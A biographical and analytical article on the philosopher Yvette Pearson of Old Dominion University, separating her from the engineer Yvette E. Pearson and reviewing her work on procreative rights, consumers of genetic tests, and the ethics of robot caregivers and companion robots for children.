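# Yvette Pearson, philosopher of robot ethics at Old Dominion University, and the engineer of the same name

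## Who is Yvette Pearson, and which career is hers?

Yvette Pearson is a philosopher and senior administrator at Old Dominion University (ODU), a public university in Norfolk, Virginia. She works in applied ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies moral questions in medicine, business and technology. She is best known for a series of papers with Jason Borenstein of the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) about robots that look after people or keep children company. She has also written on reproduction, genetic testing and how organisations act in a crisis.

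A second academic, the civil engineer Yvette E. Pearson, has the same name. She worked at Rice University in Houston and then at the University of Texas at Dallas, and is known for her work on accreditation (the outside review that certifies that a degree programme meets set standards) and on widening access to engineering. The two have no degree, field or employer in common. Old Dominion University's staff profile, *Yvette Pearson*, lists the philosopher's degrees. The engineer's degrees are in SWE Magazine's *Yvette E. Pearson, Ph.D., P.E.*, which the Society of Women Engineers published when it gave her a teaching award. A February 2026 announcement by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) gives her present post.

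| | Pearson, the philosopher | Yvette E. Pearson, the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Applied ethics | Civil engineering and engineering education |
| First degree | BA in philosophy, University of San Diego, 1993 | BS in civil engineering, Southern University |
| Master's degree | MA in philosophy, University of Miami, 1997 | MS in chemistry, Southern University |
| Doctorate | PhD in philosophy, University of Miami, 2002 | PhD in engineering and applied science, University of New Orleans |
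| Earlier posts | Tenured associate professor at ODU from 2010; head of department there in 2018 | Programme director, National Science Foundation; associate dean at Rice, 2016 to August 2021; vice president for diversity, equity and inclusion at UT Dallas from August 2021 |
| Post in 2026 | Vice provost, ODU (April) | Associate dean, UT Dallas (February) |

The two women are easy to confuse. Both sign their work Yvette E. Pearson, and both moved from teaching into administration. Even their job titles overlap, since the engineer was Rice's associate dean for accreditation, assessment, and strategic initiatives, and the philosopher is vice provost for faculty affairs and strategic initiatives. Their subjects also overlap. ASCE gave the engineer its 2026 education award partly for programmes that teach ethics, and the philosopher has been an editor for the journal *Science and Engineering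 Ethics*. Readers can identify the engineer by the letters P.E. after her name, for licensed professional engineer, and the philosopher by her co-authors Borenstein, Yuping Liu-Thompkins or Burton St. John III.

### The career at Old Dominion

Pearson's profile does not say when she was appointed, but she was almost certainly on the staff by 2006, when she and Liu-Thompkins, a marketing scholar at ODU, had a $17,000 university grant to study the marketing of genetic tests. The university's governing board approved her tenure and promotion to associate professor on 17 June 2010, according to Old Dominion University's *Board of Visitors Approves Tenure, Emeritus Appointments*. American universities usually decide on tenure in a professor's sixth year, which would fit an arrival in about 2004.

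Her early honours were for teaching. The College of Arts and Letters gave her its Robert L. Stern Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2009, and in 2014 she was one of two faculty members named University Professor, according to Old Dominion University's *Faculty, Administrators Honored at Annual Dinner* (2014). The title is a permanent honour rather than a rank, and the university reserves it for tenured faculty who are outstanding teachers of undergraduates. Under the current rules, a nominee must have taught at least three undergraduate courses a year for three years. The nomination must then pass a secret ballot of tenured colleagues and reviews by the dean and a committee of existing holders before the provost decides. Recipients get $3,000 a year for four years for professional development.

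She was still an associate professor in 2018, when the university's Women's Caucus named her its Woman of the Year. By then she was chair of Philosophy and Religious Studies. According to Old Dominion University's *Dr. Yvette Pearson*, the colleagues who nominated her also cited her time as interim chair of Women's Studies and her mentoring of women across the campus. By 2012 she was co-director of the university's Institute for Ethics and Public Affairs.

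Pearson moved into the provost's office later. CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider for which she made a course on healthcare robots, lists her as professor of philosophy and interim vice provost in its biography *Yvette Pearson, PhD*. The biography is undated, so it shows only that she was interim vice provost before she became full vice provost, both between the 2018 award and April 2026. Old Dominion University's *Executive Leadership* lists her responsibilities as faculty appointments and the policies that govern them, the training and mentoring of professors, chairs and deans, international programmes, and teaching awards. Nominations for the title she won in 2014 now go to her office.

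The same biography lists her as an associate editor of *Science and Engineering Ethics* and of the Online Ethics Center, a library of teaching and reference material on ethics in science and engineering. It dates from her time as interim vice provost, so it is good evidence that she held both editorships but weaker evidence that she still holds them.

### Is there a right to have children?

Pearson first worked on reproduction and turned to robots fairly late. Her first listed grant, $5,000 in August 2005, was for a project on regulating the American fertility industry, titled "Goodbye to Unbridled Medicine". Two years later she published "Storks, Cabbage Patches, and the Right to Procreate" in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*. Its argument goes well beyond regulating clinics.

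Public debate about reproduction tends to focus on unusual cases, such as fertility treatment late in life. Pearson asks why ordinary conception should escape the same questions. She answers that most people assume a right to procreate, which ends the discussion before anyone considers how a particular decision to have a child will affect others. She therefore examines possible foundations for the right. One is the "procreative liberty" of the legal scholar John Robertson, who gave the freedom to have or avoid having children presumptive priority, so that anyone who wants to limit it must first show that exercising it would do serious harm. Pearson considers his account thoughtful, but none of the foundations she examines persuades her that the right exists.

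Pearson also objects to the language of rights itself, because it directs attention to the person claiming the right. Having children places burdens on other people, some of them heavy, and she thinks the ethics of reproduction should begin with what prospective parents owe those people.

Her conclusion is more limited than the title may suggest. She holds that nobody has yet given a compelling account of the right to procreate, and that neither policy nor medical practice should rest on it until somebody does. She does not claim that no account could ever succeed. Her conclusion also does not imply that a state may decide who has children, though state interference raises the hard cases for her argument. She mentions two. In one, which she takes from the bioethicist Grant Gillett, the Chinese government compelled women to use a type of contraceptive device that left 90 per cent of them sterile.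 A right against interference with one's body is enough to condemn that, without a right to procreate. In the other, a Wisconsin court ordered David Oakley to father no more children until he had paid the child support he owed. The order did not interfere with Oakley's body, so anyone who thinks it wrong needs another ground for objecting, and a right to procreate is the obvious one.

### What buyers of genetic tests know, and think they know

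Her work on genetics shows the same unease about a lightly regulated industry. In *Direct-to-Consumer Marketing of Predictive Medical Genetic Tests*, Liu (later Liu-Thompkins) and Pearson (2008) reviewed the law on tests that companies sell directly to the public, analysed how the companies advertised online, and recommended changes in policy. The follow-up, which was about the buyers, is the only substantial quantitative research among Pearson's publications on medicine.

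In *Consuming Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Tests*, Pearson and Liu-Thompkins (2012) set out to measure genetic literacy, or how much a person knows about genes, and calibration, the match between what people know and what they think they know. People are badly calibrated when they are sure of a false belief or doubt a true one. The distinction between literacy and calibration matters for consent because buyers who know little can ask a doctor, but they have no reason to if they feel well informed.

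The first of two studies was an anonymous online survey of 354 students at a large mid-Atlantic university, with a median age of 21. They began by rating their own grasp of genetics. Then they took a 25-question multiple-choice test, adapted from an established instrument, and afterwards estimated how many answers they had got right. The calibration score is a subtraction:

calibration = estimated percentage correct − actual percentage correct

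A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The size of the gap, whatever its sign, gives the extent of the error.

The average student got 43.3 per cent right, or about 11 questions of 25, where blind guessing among five options would have produced 5. Students guessed that they had scored 36.9 per cent, some six points too low. This was surprising because research on consumers usually finds overconfidence, and Pearson and Liu-Thompkins had based much of their case for the study on the dangers of overconfidence. Women scored slightly higher than men (45 against 41.3 per cent, a gap just short of the usual threshold for significance) yet underestimated themselves by about 10 points. Men's guesses were close to correct on average because their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but individual men missed by nearly 15 points.

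The 45 students in life sciences averaged 54 per cent on the test, against 42 for everyone else, but they judged their own performance no more accurately. Students who had taken a college biology course also scored higher, at 48.9 per cent against 38.5. Pearson and Liu-Thompkins report that the course made calibration significantly worse, but this result is somewhat doubtful. They give an F statistic of 224 for a gap of 1.5 points (17.6 against 16.1), while a four-point gap between men and women, in groups of about the same size, produced a t of 2.71, which corresponds to an F of roughly 7. The smaller gap should not have a much larger F, so the course probably had little effect on calibration.

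The finding with most bearing on policy is that students who rated their own expertise more highly had a stronger intention to buy. Pearson and Liu-Thompkins put these self-ratings and the students' knowledge scores into one regression. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated expertise went with a rise of 0.27 standard deviations in intention to buy, while actual knowledge had no significant effect. Among the life scientists alone, greater knowledge may have gone with a weaker intention to buy, but the evidence is weak, with 45 people and a p-value of 0.06. Pearson and Liu-Thompkins call the main result alarming. However, it is a correlation among students who on the whole did not want the tests on offer. Their average intention to buy was 2.56 on an eight-point scale, and the researchers concede that students may simply have thought the tests too expensive.

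The second study was an experiment to see whether teaching could help. The researchers randomly assigned 181 business students to six groups. A control group took a shortened, 16-question test without a lesson. The other five groups first took a short, four-part online lesson drawn from US National Institutes of Health material. One of these groups got only the lesson. The other four also answered true-or-false questions, either after each part or all at the end, and were told either just whether they were right or also why. The lesson improved both knowledge and calibration. Students learned more from instant feedback than from delayed feedback, and the combination of delayed and brief feedback did worst. With about 30 students per group and a test right after the lesson, the experiment is evidence about learning over an hour or so, but doesn't show how much anyone would remember when a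 test kit went on sale.

In *Can Genetic Knowledge Tell Us The Difference*, the study's press release on PR Newswire, Pearson and Liu-Thompkins argue that because the tests have so little oversight, it is vital to educate consumers, including about the limits of their own knowledge. But if, as in the study's results, most people underrate what they know and those who feel more knowledgeable are more likely to buy, then helping people judge their knowledge accurately could increase sales. Pearson and Liu-Thompkins would not count that as a failure, since their aim is for consumers to make informed decisions, not to buy fewer tests.

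Pearson's university profile lists the paper under a different title, nearly identical to that of a talk the pair gave in 2009, and puts Liu-Thompkins first, although Pearson is the first author on the published version.

### Companies, universities and crises

"Taking Conflicts of Interest Seriously without Overdoing It", which Pearson and Borenstein published in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* in 2009, deals with partnerships between universities and industry. A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge impartially, such as a researcher testing a drug, also stands to gain from one answer. Pearson and Borenstein's position, as the title indicates, is that such conflicts need a serious response but not an excessive one. A response severe enough to end the partnerships would also end whatever good they do.

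She worked with Burton St. John III on what companies say and do when something has gone wrong. Their 2016 article in the *Journal of Media Ethics* tries to move beyond the familiar idea that the public-relations officer serves as the company's conscience. That idea has obvious problems. If conscience is one department's job, everyone else has a reason to leave it to that department, which also has to make the company look good. Their book, *Crisis Communication and Crisis Management: An Ethical Approach*, followed in 2017. She has also taught crisis communication ethics, along with bioethics and business ethics, according to American Scientist's *Yvette Pearson*.

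### Borenstein, and the turn to robots

Jason Borenstein is also a philosopher by training, with undergraduate degrees in biology and philosophy from Emory University and a doctorate in philosophy from Miami. According to his curriculum vitae, Georgia Tech's *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D.*, he taught at Georgia Tech from 2001, apart from a year at Georgia State University, and directed Georgia Tech's research-ethics programmes for graduate students from 2006. In March 2023 he became a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, where he runs grants for research on ethics. Both he and Pearson have ties to the Online Ethics Center. He took on a three-year term as its editor for research ethics in July 2017, according to Georgia Tech's *Borenstein Appointed Editorial Board Leader for NAE Research Ethics Center* (2017).

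Neither of their official biographies explains how they came to work together. They most likely met in Miami, where Pearson took her master's degree in 1997 and her doctorate in 2002. Borenstein taught in the same philosophy department from 1997 to 2001, first as a graduate student. Their first joint article was the one on conflicts of interest, and their first on robots came a year later, in 2010. Borenstein probably introduced the subject, since he had published on the ethics of autonomous military robots in 2008, when Pearson's articles were all about reproduction, stem cells and genetics. They wrote at least six more pieces on robots together, the latest in 2021. These were about care in old age and childhood, and about how robots might affect children's play and their emotional and moral development.

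These papers repeatedly use the terms "robot caregiver" and "companion robot." A robot caregiver looks after someone or helps a person do so, which includes both a machine that would replace a nurse and one that helps a nurse lift a patient. A companion robot is made to keep someone company, though Pearson and Borenstein use the term broadly to include caregivers, playmates, assistive devices and toys. The same robot can therefore be both, such as one that reminds an old man to take his pills and chats with him over breakfast.

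## What have Pearson and Borenstein argued about robots that give care?

Pearson and Borenstein judge a robot caregiver by what it enables both carers and the people receiving care to do. Their standard is the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to judge how well people's lives are going. They first applied it to robot care in general in 2010, and then to disabled children's play in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children’s Capability* (2011), which appeared in print in 2013.

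### What counts as a capability

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something worthwhile. Sen and Nussbaum use "functioning" for what a person actually does or is. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, so their functioning is the same, but only the person fasting could eat.

In 2010 Borenstein and Pearson distinguished access to a computer, or skill with a word processor, from a capability, which means being able to choose from a range of options. Owning a device is not enough to give someone a capability. A woman with severe arthritis may own a computer but be unable to use it because nobody has adapted the keyboard. Similarly, a robot that a nursing home runs at fixed hours may work perfectly but leave the residents with no more choice than before.

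Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or forming and pursuing one's own idea of a good life; affiliation, or living with other people and having their respect; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Amanda Sharkey explains in *Robots and Human Dignity* that Nussbaum thinks a dignified life requires a minimum level of each. A robot that keeps a man fed, washed and safe therefore can't make up for his having nobody to talk to. Sharkey opens with a similar case, in which a humanoid robot brings food to an old woman who has had no visitors for days. The woman tells her robot seal that it, at least, gives her life some meaning.

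The approach also avoids a problem with just asking people whether they are satisfied, which is that people adapt their wishes to poor conditions and may be content with very little. Nussbaum cites women in developing countries who described their health and nutrition as good while showing physical signs of malnourishment. Someone who has been lonely for years may likewise be happy with a robot's company. Her answer deserves some weight, but it doesn't show that she has ever had the chance of anything better.

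Pearson and Borenstein see a further advantage over moral theories that may put too much weight on the capacity for rational thought. Many of the people who need the most care have dementia or a cognitive impairment, and those theories suit them poorly.

### Freedom for the person cared for and for the carer

The title of the 2010 paper asks whether robot caregivers are "harbingers of expanded freedom for all", and "all" includes human carers. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) had brought capabilities into the debate before Borenstein and Pearson, who cite him. He proposed a modified capabilities approach in response to objections to replacing human care with intelligent machines.

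They want the approach to guide both how engineers design robot caregivers and how people use them, since good design doesn't guarantee good use. Robert Sparrow's *Robots in aged care*, for example, imagines a nursing home of the future where some residents steer their robotic wheelchairs by joystick or voice, while others seem to go wherever the chair takes them. The technology is much the same for both groups, but only the residents who steer have gained any freedom.

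Borenstein and Pearson hope that robots will make it easier for people receiving care to deal with their physical and social surroundings. Sharkey describes the case of Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke and needed a night-time carer to help her to the toilet. She was denied one and lost her appeal. A reliable robot could have given her back the option of using the toilet at night, but so could a carer. The capabilities approach gives no reason to prefer the robot unless it offers something the carer does not, or no carer is available.

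Carers would mainly gain time. Pearson and Borenstein cite a 2006 study by Murphy and colleagues in which nearly all the carers of disabled children reported harm to their mental or physical health. Carers often neglected their own medical problems because they had no time, no respite and nobody else to take over. A competent robot could give them some relief. Pearson and Borenstein assume that the children would benefit too, though they concede that researchers do not fully understand how a carer's poor health affects a disabled child.

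The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a difficulty for this view in 2011. She argued that caring also benefits the carer, because it develops virtues such as empathy and reciprocity, and that people who leave the work to machines may lose the chance to acquire them. She drew partly on Nussbaum's own list, arguing that carers could lose affiliation, practical reason and emotional development. Pearson and Borenstein reply that robots might limit the damage done by adults who neglect their duties or perform them badly. That is a reasonable point about protecting children, but it doesn't address what carers could lose.

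Pearson and Borenstein have a better answer in their remarks on respite. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, develop Vallor's argument by asking what makes caring meaningful to carers. They single out skill, virtue, purpose and a good fit with the rest of the carer's life, and they criticise earlier work, including the 2010 paper, for discussing carers mainly in terms of the burden of care. That criticism is less fair to the play paper, in which Pearson and Borenstein hope that carers will use the time they save to play with the child. Voinea and Wangmo also warn that carers under heavy stress can suffer "empathy fatigue", so a robot that does the lifting at night might protect a carer's empathy. Whether a carer gains or loses overall probably depends on which tasks she gives up, and Vallor's worry is strongest where a robot takes over companionship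 as well as chores.

Borenstein and Pearson deliberately took no position in the 2010 paper on whether people might one day wrong a robot by mistreating it, though they doubted this would arise in the foreseeable future. They also deliberately left out safety, which is a more serious gap. Sparrow and Sparrow had pointed out in *In the hands of machines* (2006) that a robot strong enough to lift a person would have to be heavy and powerful, and could crush someone if it fell. Since life and bodily health are on Nussbaum's list, a full capabilities test of a lifting robot would have to begin with safety.

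In their chapter *Robot Caregivers* (2011), part of an MIT Press collection often dated 2012, Borenstein and Pearson widened the subject to care across the human lifespan. Darlei Dall’Agnol, in *CARING ROBOTS*, says the chapter assumes a capability approach based on human flourishing, and raises questions that such an approach leaves open, including whether a caring robot would need feelings such as sympathy. Their 2016 chapter in the anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* reprints the 2010 paper.

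### Would robots add to human care or replace it?

Pearson and Borenstein's main safeguard is that robots should add to human care. In the play paper, they assume a human carer will still be present much of the time and describe robots as one more option for families, not necessarily the best one.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, accept part of this in principle. They say robots could improve care by helping staff to turn bedridden residents or carry meal trays, as long as the home does not then cut staff or hours, but they expect that it would. By their figures, staff account for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and providers have few ways to raise their income, so a manager who buys a robot will be tempted to pay for it by spending less on wages.

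The lost hours would matter because practical help and company usually come together. For many frail people, the only regular visitors are those who wash them or clean their rooms, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could deprive someone of a weekly conversation. Sparrow and Sparrow add that telling a cleaner where to put the furniture gives an old person a little control and also another person's respect, which an obedient machine cannot give.

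Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* shares the concern, listing reduced human contact first among six ethical problems. Reduced contact may also harm health. Sharkey cites a study of 2,513 men in which a decline in social engagement between midlife and old age was associated with a higher risk of dementia. Early dementia can make people withdraw, so the study doesn't prove that isolation causes the disease, but it is a reason to be careful about reducing contact.

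Pearson and Borenstein respond to the charge that robots will encourage neglect. They point out that people who want to escape their duties can already use the television, and that robots will not inevitably make these people worse. They add that leaving someone with a robot is not always neglect, since a child may be safer with a machine than with a drunk or distraught adult. These replies answer the claim that robots must lead to neglect, but they are much less effective against Sparrow and Sparrow, whose argument is about institutions that are short of money. Pearson and Borenstein do not say who would enforce the rule that robots should add to human care. A government could enforce it by making funding depend on a minimum number of staff hours per resident, which the capabilities approach does not rule out.

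Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction has its own weaknesses. Their evidence is Australian and twenty years old. They also doubt that robots will be cheaper than care workers, because care workers are badly paid and robots need engineers to maintain them. If they are right, managers have less reason to replace staff with robots.

Sparrow and Sparrow's objection about deception would apply even if no home cut its staff. They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, so an old man who feels loved by one is usually mistaken, and whoever gave him the robot to make him feel loved intended that mistake. They compare his life to one spent in Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which supplies a perfect illusion of a better life. Most people want to have friends and would not be satisfied with only believing that they did.

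Borenstein and Pearson observe in the 2010 paper that someone with severe dementia might also mistake relatives for care staff. This shows that false beliefs are not unique to robot care, but it doesn't answer most of the objection, because the relatives did not set out to mislead anyone. The objection doesn't apply to a lifting machine or a pill reminder, though. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people may enjoy a robot while knowing exactly what it is, but they expect this to do them little lasting good and compare it to having an interesting view from the window.

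### Should the robot fetch the ball?

The play paper applies the approach to one item on Nussbaum's list. Pearson and Borenstein argue that children who need a great deal of care may never learn to play, because everyone comes to see them as patients and their carers may have no energy left after the day's essential tasks. Nussbaum had similarly noticed that girls in some cultures get so little chance to play that they may not know how. Play also lets children practise making choices at low risk, which they need to do to become independent adults.

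Pearson and Borenstein value play as more than preparation for adult life. They think it may matter even more for a child who will never be able to take part in politics or do the things that usually earn approval, and that carers should make the most of whatever time a child with a short life expectancy has. They also warn against blaming a child's impairment for every limit, since a child may be unable to read because there is no school rather than because of a severe cognitive impairment.

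A practical problem is how much the robot should do. Suppose a ball is just out of reach of a child with a physical impairment. The robot could fetch it on command or leave the child to find a way of getting it. Pearson and Borenstein do not choose between the two, but they want to prevent only excessive frustration, since some frustration is part of normal development. They mention "vulnerable child syndrome", in which parents hold a child back by being too protective.

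The evidence they use is now more than fifteen years old. Pearson and Borenstein cite Prazak and colleagues (2004), who studied robot-assisted play mainly among children with physical impairments. Prazak and colleagues found that the children became too passive when the robot did too much for them. One girl played for more than an hour and said she enjoyed it because, for the first time, she could play without needing another person. A boy who also had a cognitive impairment struggled to use the robot in a helpful way. These are single cases, but they suggest that no one level of help will suit every child.

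Kim and colleagues (2010) ran a three-week study of patients with spinal-cord injuries who used a robotic arm. The arm's automatic mode was faster and took less effort, but the users preferred to control the arm manually. Pearson and Borenstein conclude that more control may sometimes be better than more help, and suggest that designers let users switch between active and passive modes.

Switching makes sense for adults, who can decide when they want help. The case of children is harder because they are still acquiring these capabilities. Nussbaum would let adults choose whether to vote, but she accepts that adults may sometimes require children to do something, as the law does with school. By the same reasoning, a carer should sometimes control the switch. The robot might fetch the ball when the child can't reach it, and wait when the child could get it with some effort. To apply that rule,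 the carer has to know what the child can do.

Poletz and colleagues (2010) studied preschool children whose impairments had led people to regard them as "untestable", and found that teachers underestimated the children until they saw what the children could do with a robot. Pearson and Borenstein take this as evidence that highly structured play with robots may be neither necessary nor desirable. That goes somewhat beyond the finding they quote, because it is about "robot tasks", and tasks usually have some structure. The study better supports their claim that robots can help carers understand a child. It also gives them a good reason to keep people involved, since the teachers learned about the children by watching them.

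Pearson and Borenstein caution that many of the experiments took place in controlled settings and may not show what would happen over months or years. They add that roboticists carried out many of the studies and may have been too enthusiastic about their own technology.

### Who decides how robots are used?

The argument so far has mostly been about a robot and the people around it. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, think this is too narrow a way to discuss freedom, although they do not cite Pearson and Borenstein. They draw on the idea of freedom as non-domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed. On this view, people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. A robot that collects data about an old woman's daily life could give her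 doctor or relatives more of this power, even before anyone stops her doing anything.

Some of Pareto and Coeckelbergh's examples fit easily into Pearson and Borenstein's approach. In one, robots in an imagined care home help disabled residents to dress, but at times that suit the home's timetable. The residents get dressed, which is a functioning, but have no say in when or whether to use the robot. In another, an old person accepts a robot at home only because it is better than nothing. Pareto and Coeckelbergh count this as an adapted preference, so the person's consent does not show that the robot has made her freer.

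Sparrow and Sparrow had proposed consulting older people through a deliberative poll, which reduces this problem. A representative group would spend time questioning experts, including critics of care robots, before voting. The organisers would have to offer realistic alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours or more public spending, instead of a choice between a robot and no care. This would be a better guide than an ordinary survey of attitudes. In 2010, Borenstein and Pearson cited one such survey, of 177 younger and older adults, but cautioned that it was rather small.

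Pearson and Borenstein can answer part of the political objection. They say that the capabilities approach should lead people to re-examine social attitudes and practices, and that institutions should try to reduce loneliness. But they also say that whether robots will damage human relationships depends on decisions about when and how much to use robots. They do not ask who has the power to make those decisions, which in a nursing home is often the management.

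Early research on older people gave their hopes some support. Pearson and Borenstein cite Banks and colleagues (2008), who compared robotic and living dogs in nursing homes and concluded that the robotic ones could reduce loneliness. Evidence on whether older people wanted robot carers was mixed. Sparrow and Sparrow mention a 2003 experiment in which older people were enthusiastic about a robot assistant, but suspect the participants would have liked it less if the home had introduced it without asking them. A preliminary survey in 2005 found little enthusiasm for robots in caring roles.

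Robots have been slow to move from experiments into everyday care. Barcelona's city council reported in 2020 that the social robot Misty II had become part of the lives of twenty older residents. Yet in 2024 Pareto and Coeckelbergh wrote that the use of such robots was still at the pilot stage, and that there was a lack of detailed empirical cases about their effects on freedom in its full sense. A year later Voinea and Wangmo wrote that problems with autonomy, navigation and mobility still prevented robots from fully replacing human carers, and they expected human carers to remain essential for the foreseeable future.

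Robots may therefore add to human care for now partly because they cannot yet replace it. Pearson and Borenstein's rule will matter more once a robot can do most of a carer's job. If residents became less lonely, that would not be enough to show that a home was following the rule, because robots might cheer them up while the home cut its staff. A capabilities test would also have to measure the hours of human care and what residents were now free to do.

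## What has Pearson argued about companion robots for children?

Pearson thinks a child's affection for a robot is usually harmless in itself. In her view, harm comes when the robot takes the place of parents and friends, or when a company uses the affection to get something from the child. She argues this most clearly in *Child-Robot Interaction*, an essay she wrote alone for American Scientist in 2020. She and Borenstein had already published two articles on companion robots for children. *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children* (2013) shifted the subject from play to emotions, and Pearson lists it as a source for her essay. The 2014 article dealt with how the robots should look, and a 2021 chapter dealt with children's moral development.

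### Should a robot look like a person?

In the 2014 article, Pearson and Borenstein asked whether designers ought to make companion robots look or act human, and whether they should give them a gender. Appearance matters partly because it affects how attached a child becomes. In the play paper, they had already noted that roboticists use features such as large eyes to draw strong emotional responses from children. Gender matters too, since a robot nanny with a woman's voice, for example, might teach a child that looking after people is women's work. Pearson and Borenstein suggested that asking such questions about robots could also help us see whether human institutions are as they should be.

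Moxie, a companion robot made by Embodied, shows how much designers can build into a robot's appearance. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about a foot tall, with a soft blue body, a teardrop-shaped head and large green eyes. Embodied gave it the voice of a boy of about eight so that children would easily see it as a friend rather than an authority.

### Is it bad for a child to love a robot?

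The strongest case against such bonds concerns robots that take a parent's place. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, start from evidence that children readily treat robots as companions. In one study they cite, 60 children aged five to thirteen met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one robot, Kismet, failed to speak, children said it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. They still saw the robots as possible friends after the researchers showed them how the machines worked.

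Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a robot cannot respond to a child as a good carer would. Psychologists use "attachment" for the deep emotional tie between an infant and its main carer, and a secure attachment depends on a carer who reads the infant's signals and responds to them well. A robot may respond promptly to crying, but it would also have to work out why the child is crying. A child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has suffered abuse. A good carer may realise that a child is upset over something small because her parents had a row the night before. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that a young child who relied on a robot in this way would at best form an insecure attachment, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

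Nobody could ethically run an experiment to test this, so Sharkey and Sharkey rely on indirect evidence. They draw on Harlow's work in the 1950s, in which he raised baby monkeys with artificial mothers. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered frame and explored more bravely when it was there, but they grew up with odd movements and abnormal social behaviour. Monkeys whose cloth mother swung from the ceiling did better, which suggests that a responsive robot might do less harm than a passive object. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that a robot could be better than nothing in a place like Romania's worst orphanages, but they fear that institutions would use the same argument when they really needed more staff.

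Pearson agrees about the extreme case. She and Borenstein wrote in the play paper that it is probably unwise to let a robot be the only carer that feeds and holds an infant, and that a bond with a robot is less worrying if the child is also bonding with a human carer. Sharkey and Sharkey have no objection to robots as toys, and think occasional robot care may do no more harm than a few hours of television. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about the child's age and the number of hours. Sharkey and Sharkey write mainly about children up to the age of five in long or near-exclusive robot care, while Pearson writes mainly about robots that play with, teach or comfort a child for part of the day.

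Pearson and the Sharkeys disagree about whether a robot is like any other toy. Pearson wrote in 2020 that a child's bond with a robot seems no more harmful than a bond with a toy or any other object. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a child who makes a teddy bear talk controls the game and knows it is one, whereas a robot moves and speaks by itself. They cite a study in which preschool children said much the same things about a robotic dog and a stuffed one, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robotic dog only 39 times. Pearson and Borenstein cite the same study, and they had conceded that a child's engagement with a blanket or pacifier is relatively low. The comparison with toys therefore looks too reassuring, though the stronger bond isn't necessarily harmful.

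Pearson says it is unclear whether robots isolate children more than television or video games do. She adds that critics often overlook parents who are obsessively distracted by their phones, and that a robot which seems to give a child its full attention might make up for some of this. The play paper cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's interview with a 17-year-old who preferred a robot's undivided attention to that of a father always looking at his wireless device. This shows that a robot may be better than a distracted parent, but a robot could also make it easier for parents to be distracted. Sharkey and Sharkey quote online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, including one that reads like satire, from a parent pleased that her son no longer asked to go to the park. They could not verify the reviews.

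Children may also lose interest. *The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week school trial in which pupils were excited at first but played with the robot less as the weeks passed. By the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class. In another trial, toddlers grew less interested in the robot QRIO after about two months. Sharkey and Sharkey cite what seems to be the same trial as evidence of lasting bonds. Both accounts could be right, because people can be fond of things they rarely use. Yang and colleagues mention a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots, in which 18 families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. But we may learn little from these trials about newer robots that can hold a conversation.

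### Exploitation, and the end of Moxie

Pearson worries more about companies exploiting a child's attachment to a robot than about the attachment itself. A company could use it to get private information, sell things or manipulate the child in some other way. As a precedent, she cites what she calls Facebook's "friendly fraud", in which children spent hundreds of dollars on in-game purchases without their parents' permission. She thinks a robot that a child loves could be at least as persuasive.

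This was speculation in 2020, but there is now a little evidence for part of it. In the exploratory study *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), children who made necklaces with a robot were notably inclined to follow its suggestions, and its non-verbal cues were enough to produce something like empathy. However, following a robot's suggestions about a necklace is very different from buying what it recommends.

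The shutdown of Moxie fits Pearson's account less well, because no one had to exploit children's bond with the robot to cause them distress. Embodied marketed Moxie as a way for children to learn skills such as turn-taking and empathy, and it reached tens of thousands of American families. When Embodied shut it down, apparently because the company had run out of money, videos on social media showed children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

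Pearson foresaw a smaller version of this problem when she wrote that a child in hospital might become upset if a robot broke down, needed replacing or had to stay behind when the child went home. She did not discuss a robot that stops working in every home at once because it depends on its maker's servers. A teddy bear doesn't depend on its manufacturer staying in business, so this dependence is another weakness in her comparison with toys. It also suggests that a company should plan for the end of the service before selling a child the robot, a duty missing from her 2020 recommendations.

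Embodied wrote to parents to help them explain the shutdown and offered OpenMoxie, a project meant to keep the robots running. Yang and colleagues dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control because it came at the last minute, required a lot of technical skill and offered families no support. They also surveyed 72 American adults about who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have continued. Supporters' suggestions included basic functions that would work offline, while opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence.

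Before answering, the participants watched a four-minute video of clips that the researchers had chosen because they showed distressed children, so the survey is a poor guide to how most children reacted to the loss. It is better evidence that the public shares Pearson's view that responsibility falls on several groups of adults. She lists designers, manufacturers, distributors and "other adult decision-makers".

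### Is a robot friend like Santa Claus?

Robert Sparrow's objection to robots that seem to care is, if anything, stronger for children, who are less able to see through the illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey quote him but do not condemn all such illusions, and they regard a puppet show as harmless pretence. They think the deception becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship and leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

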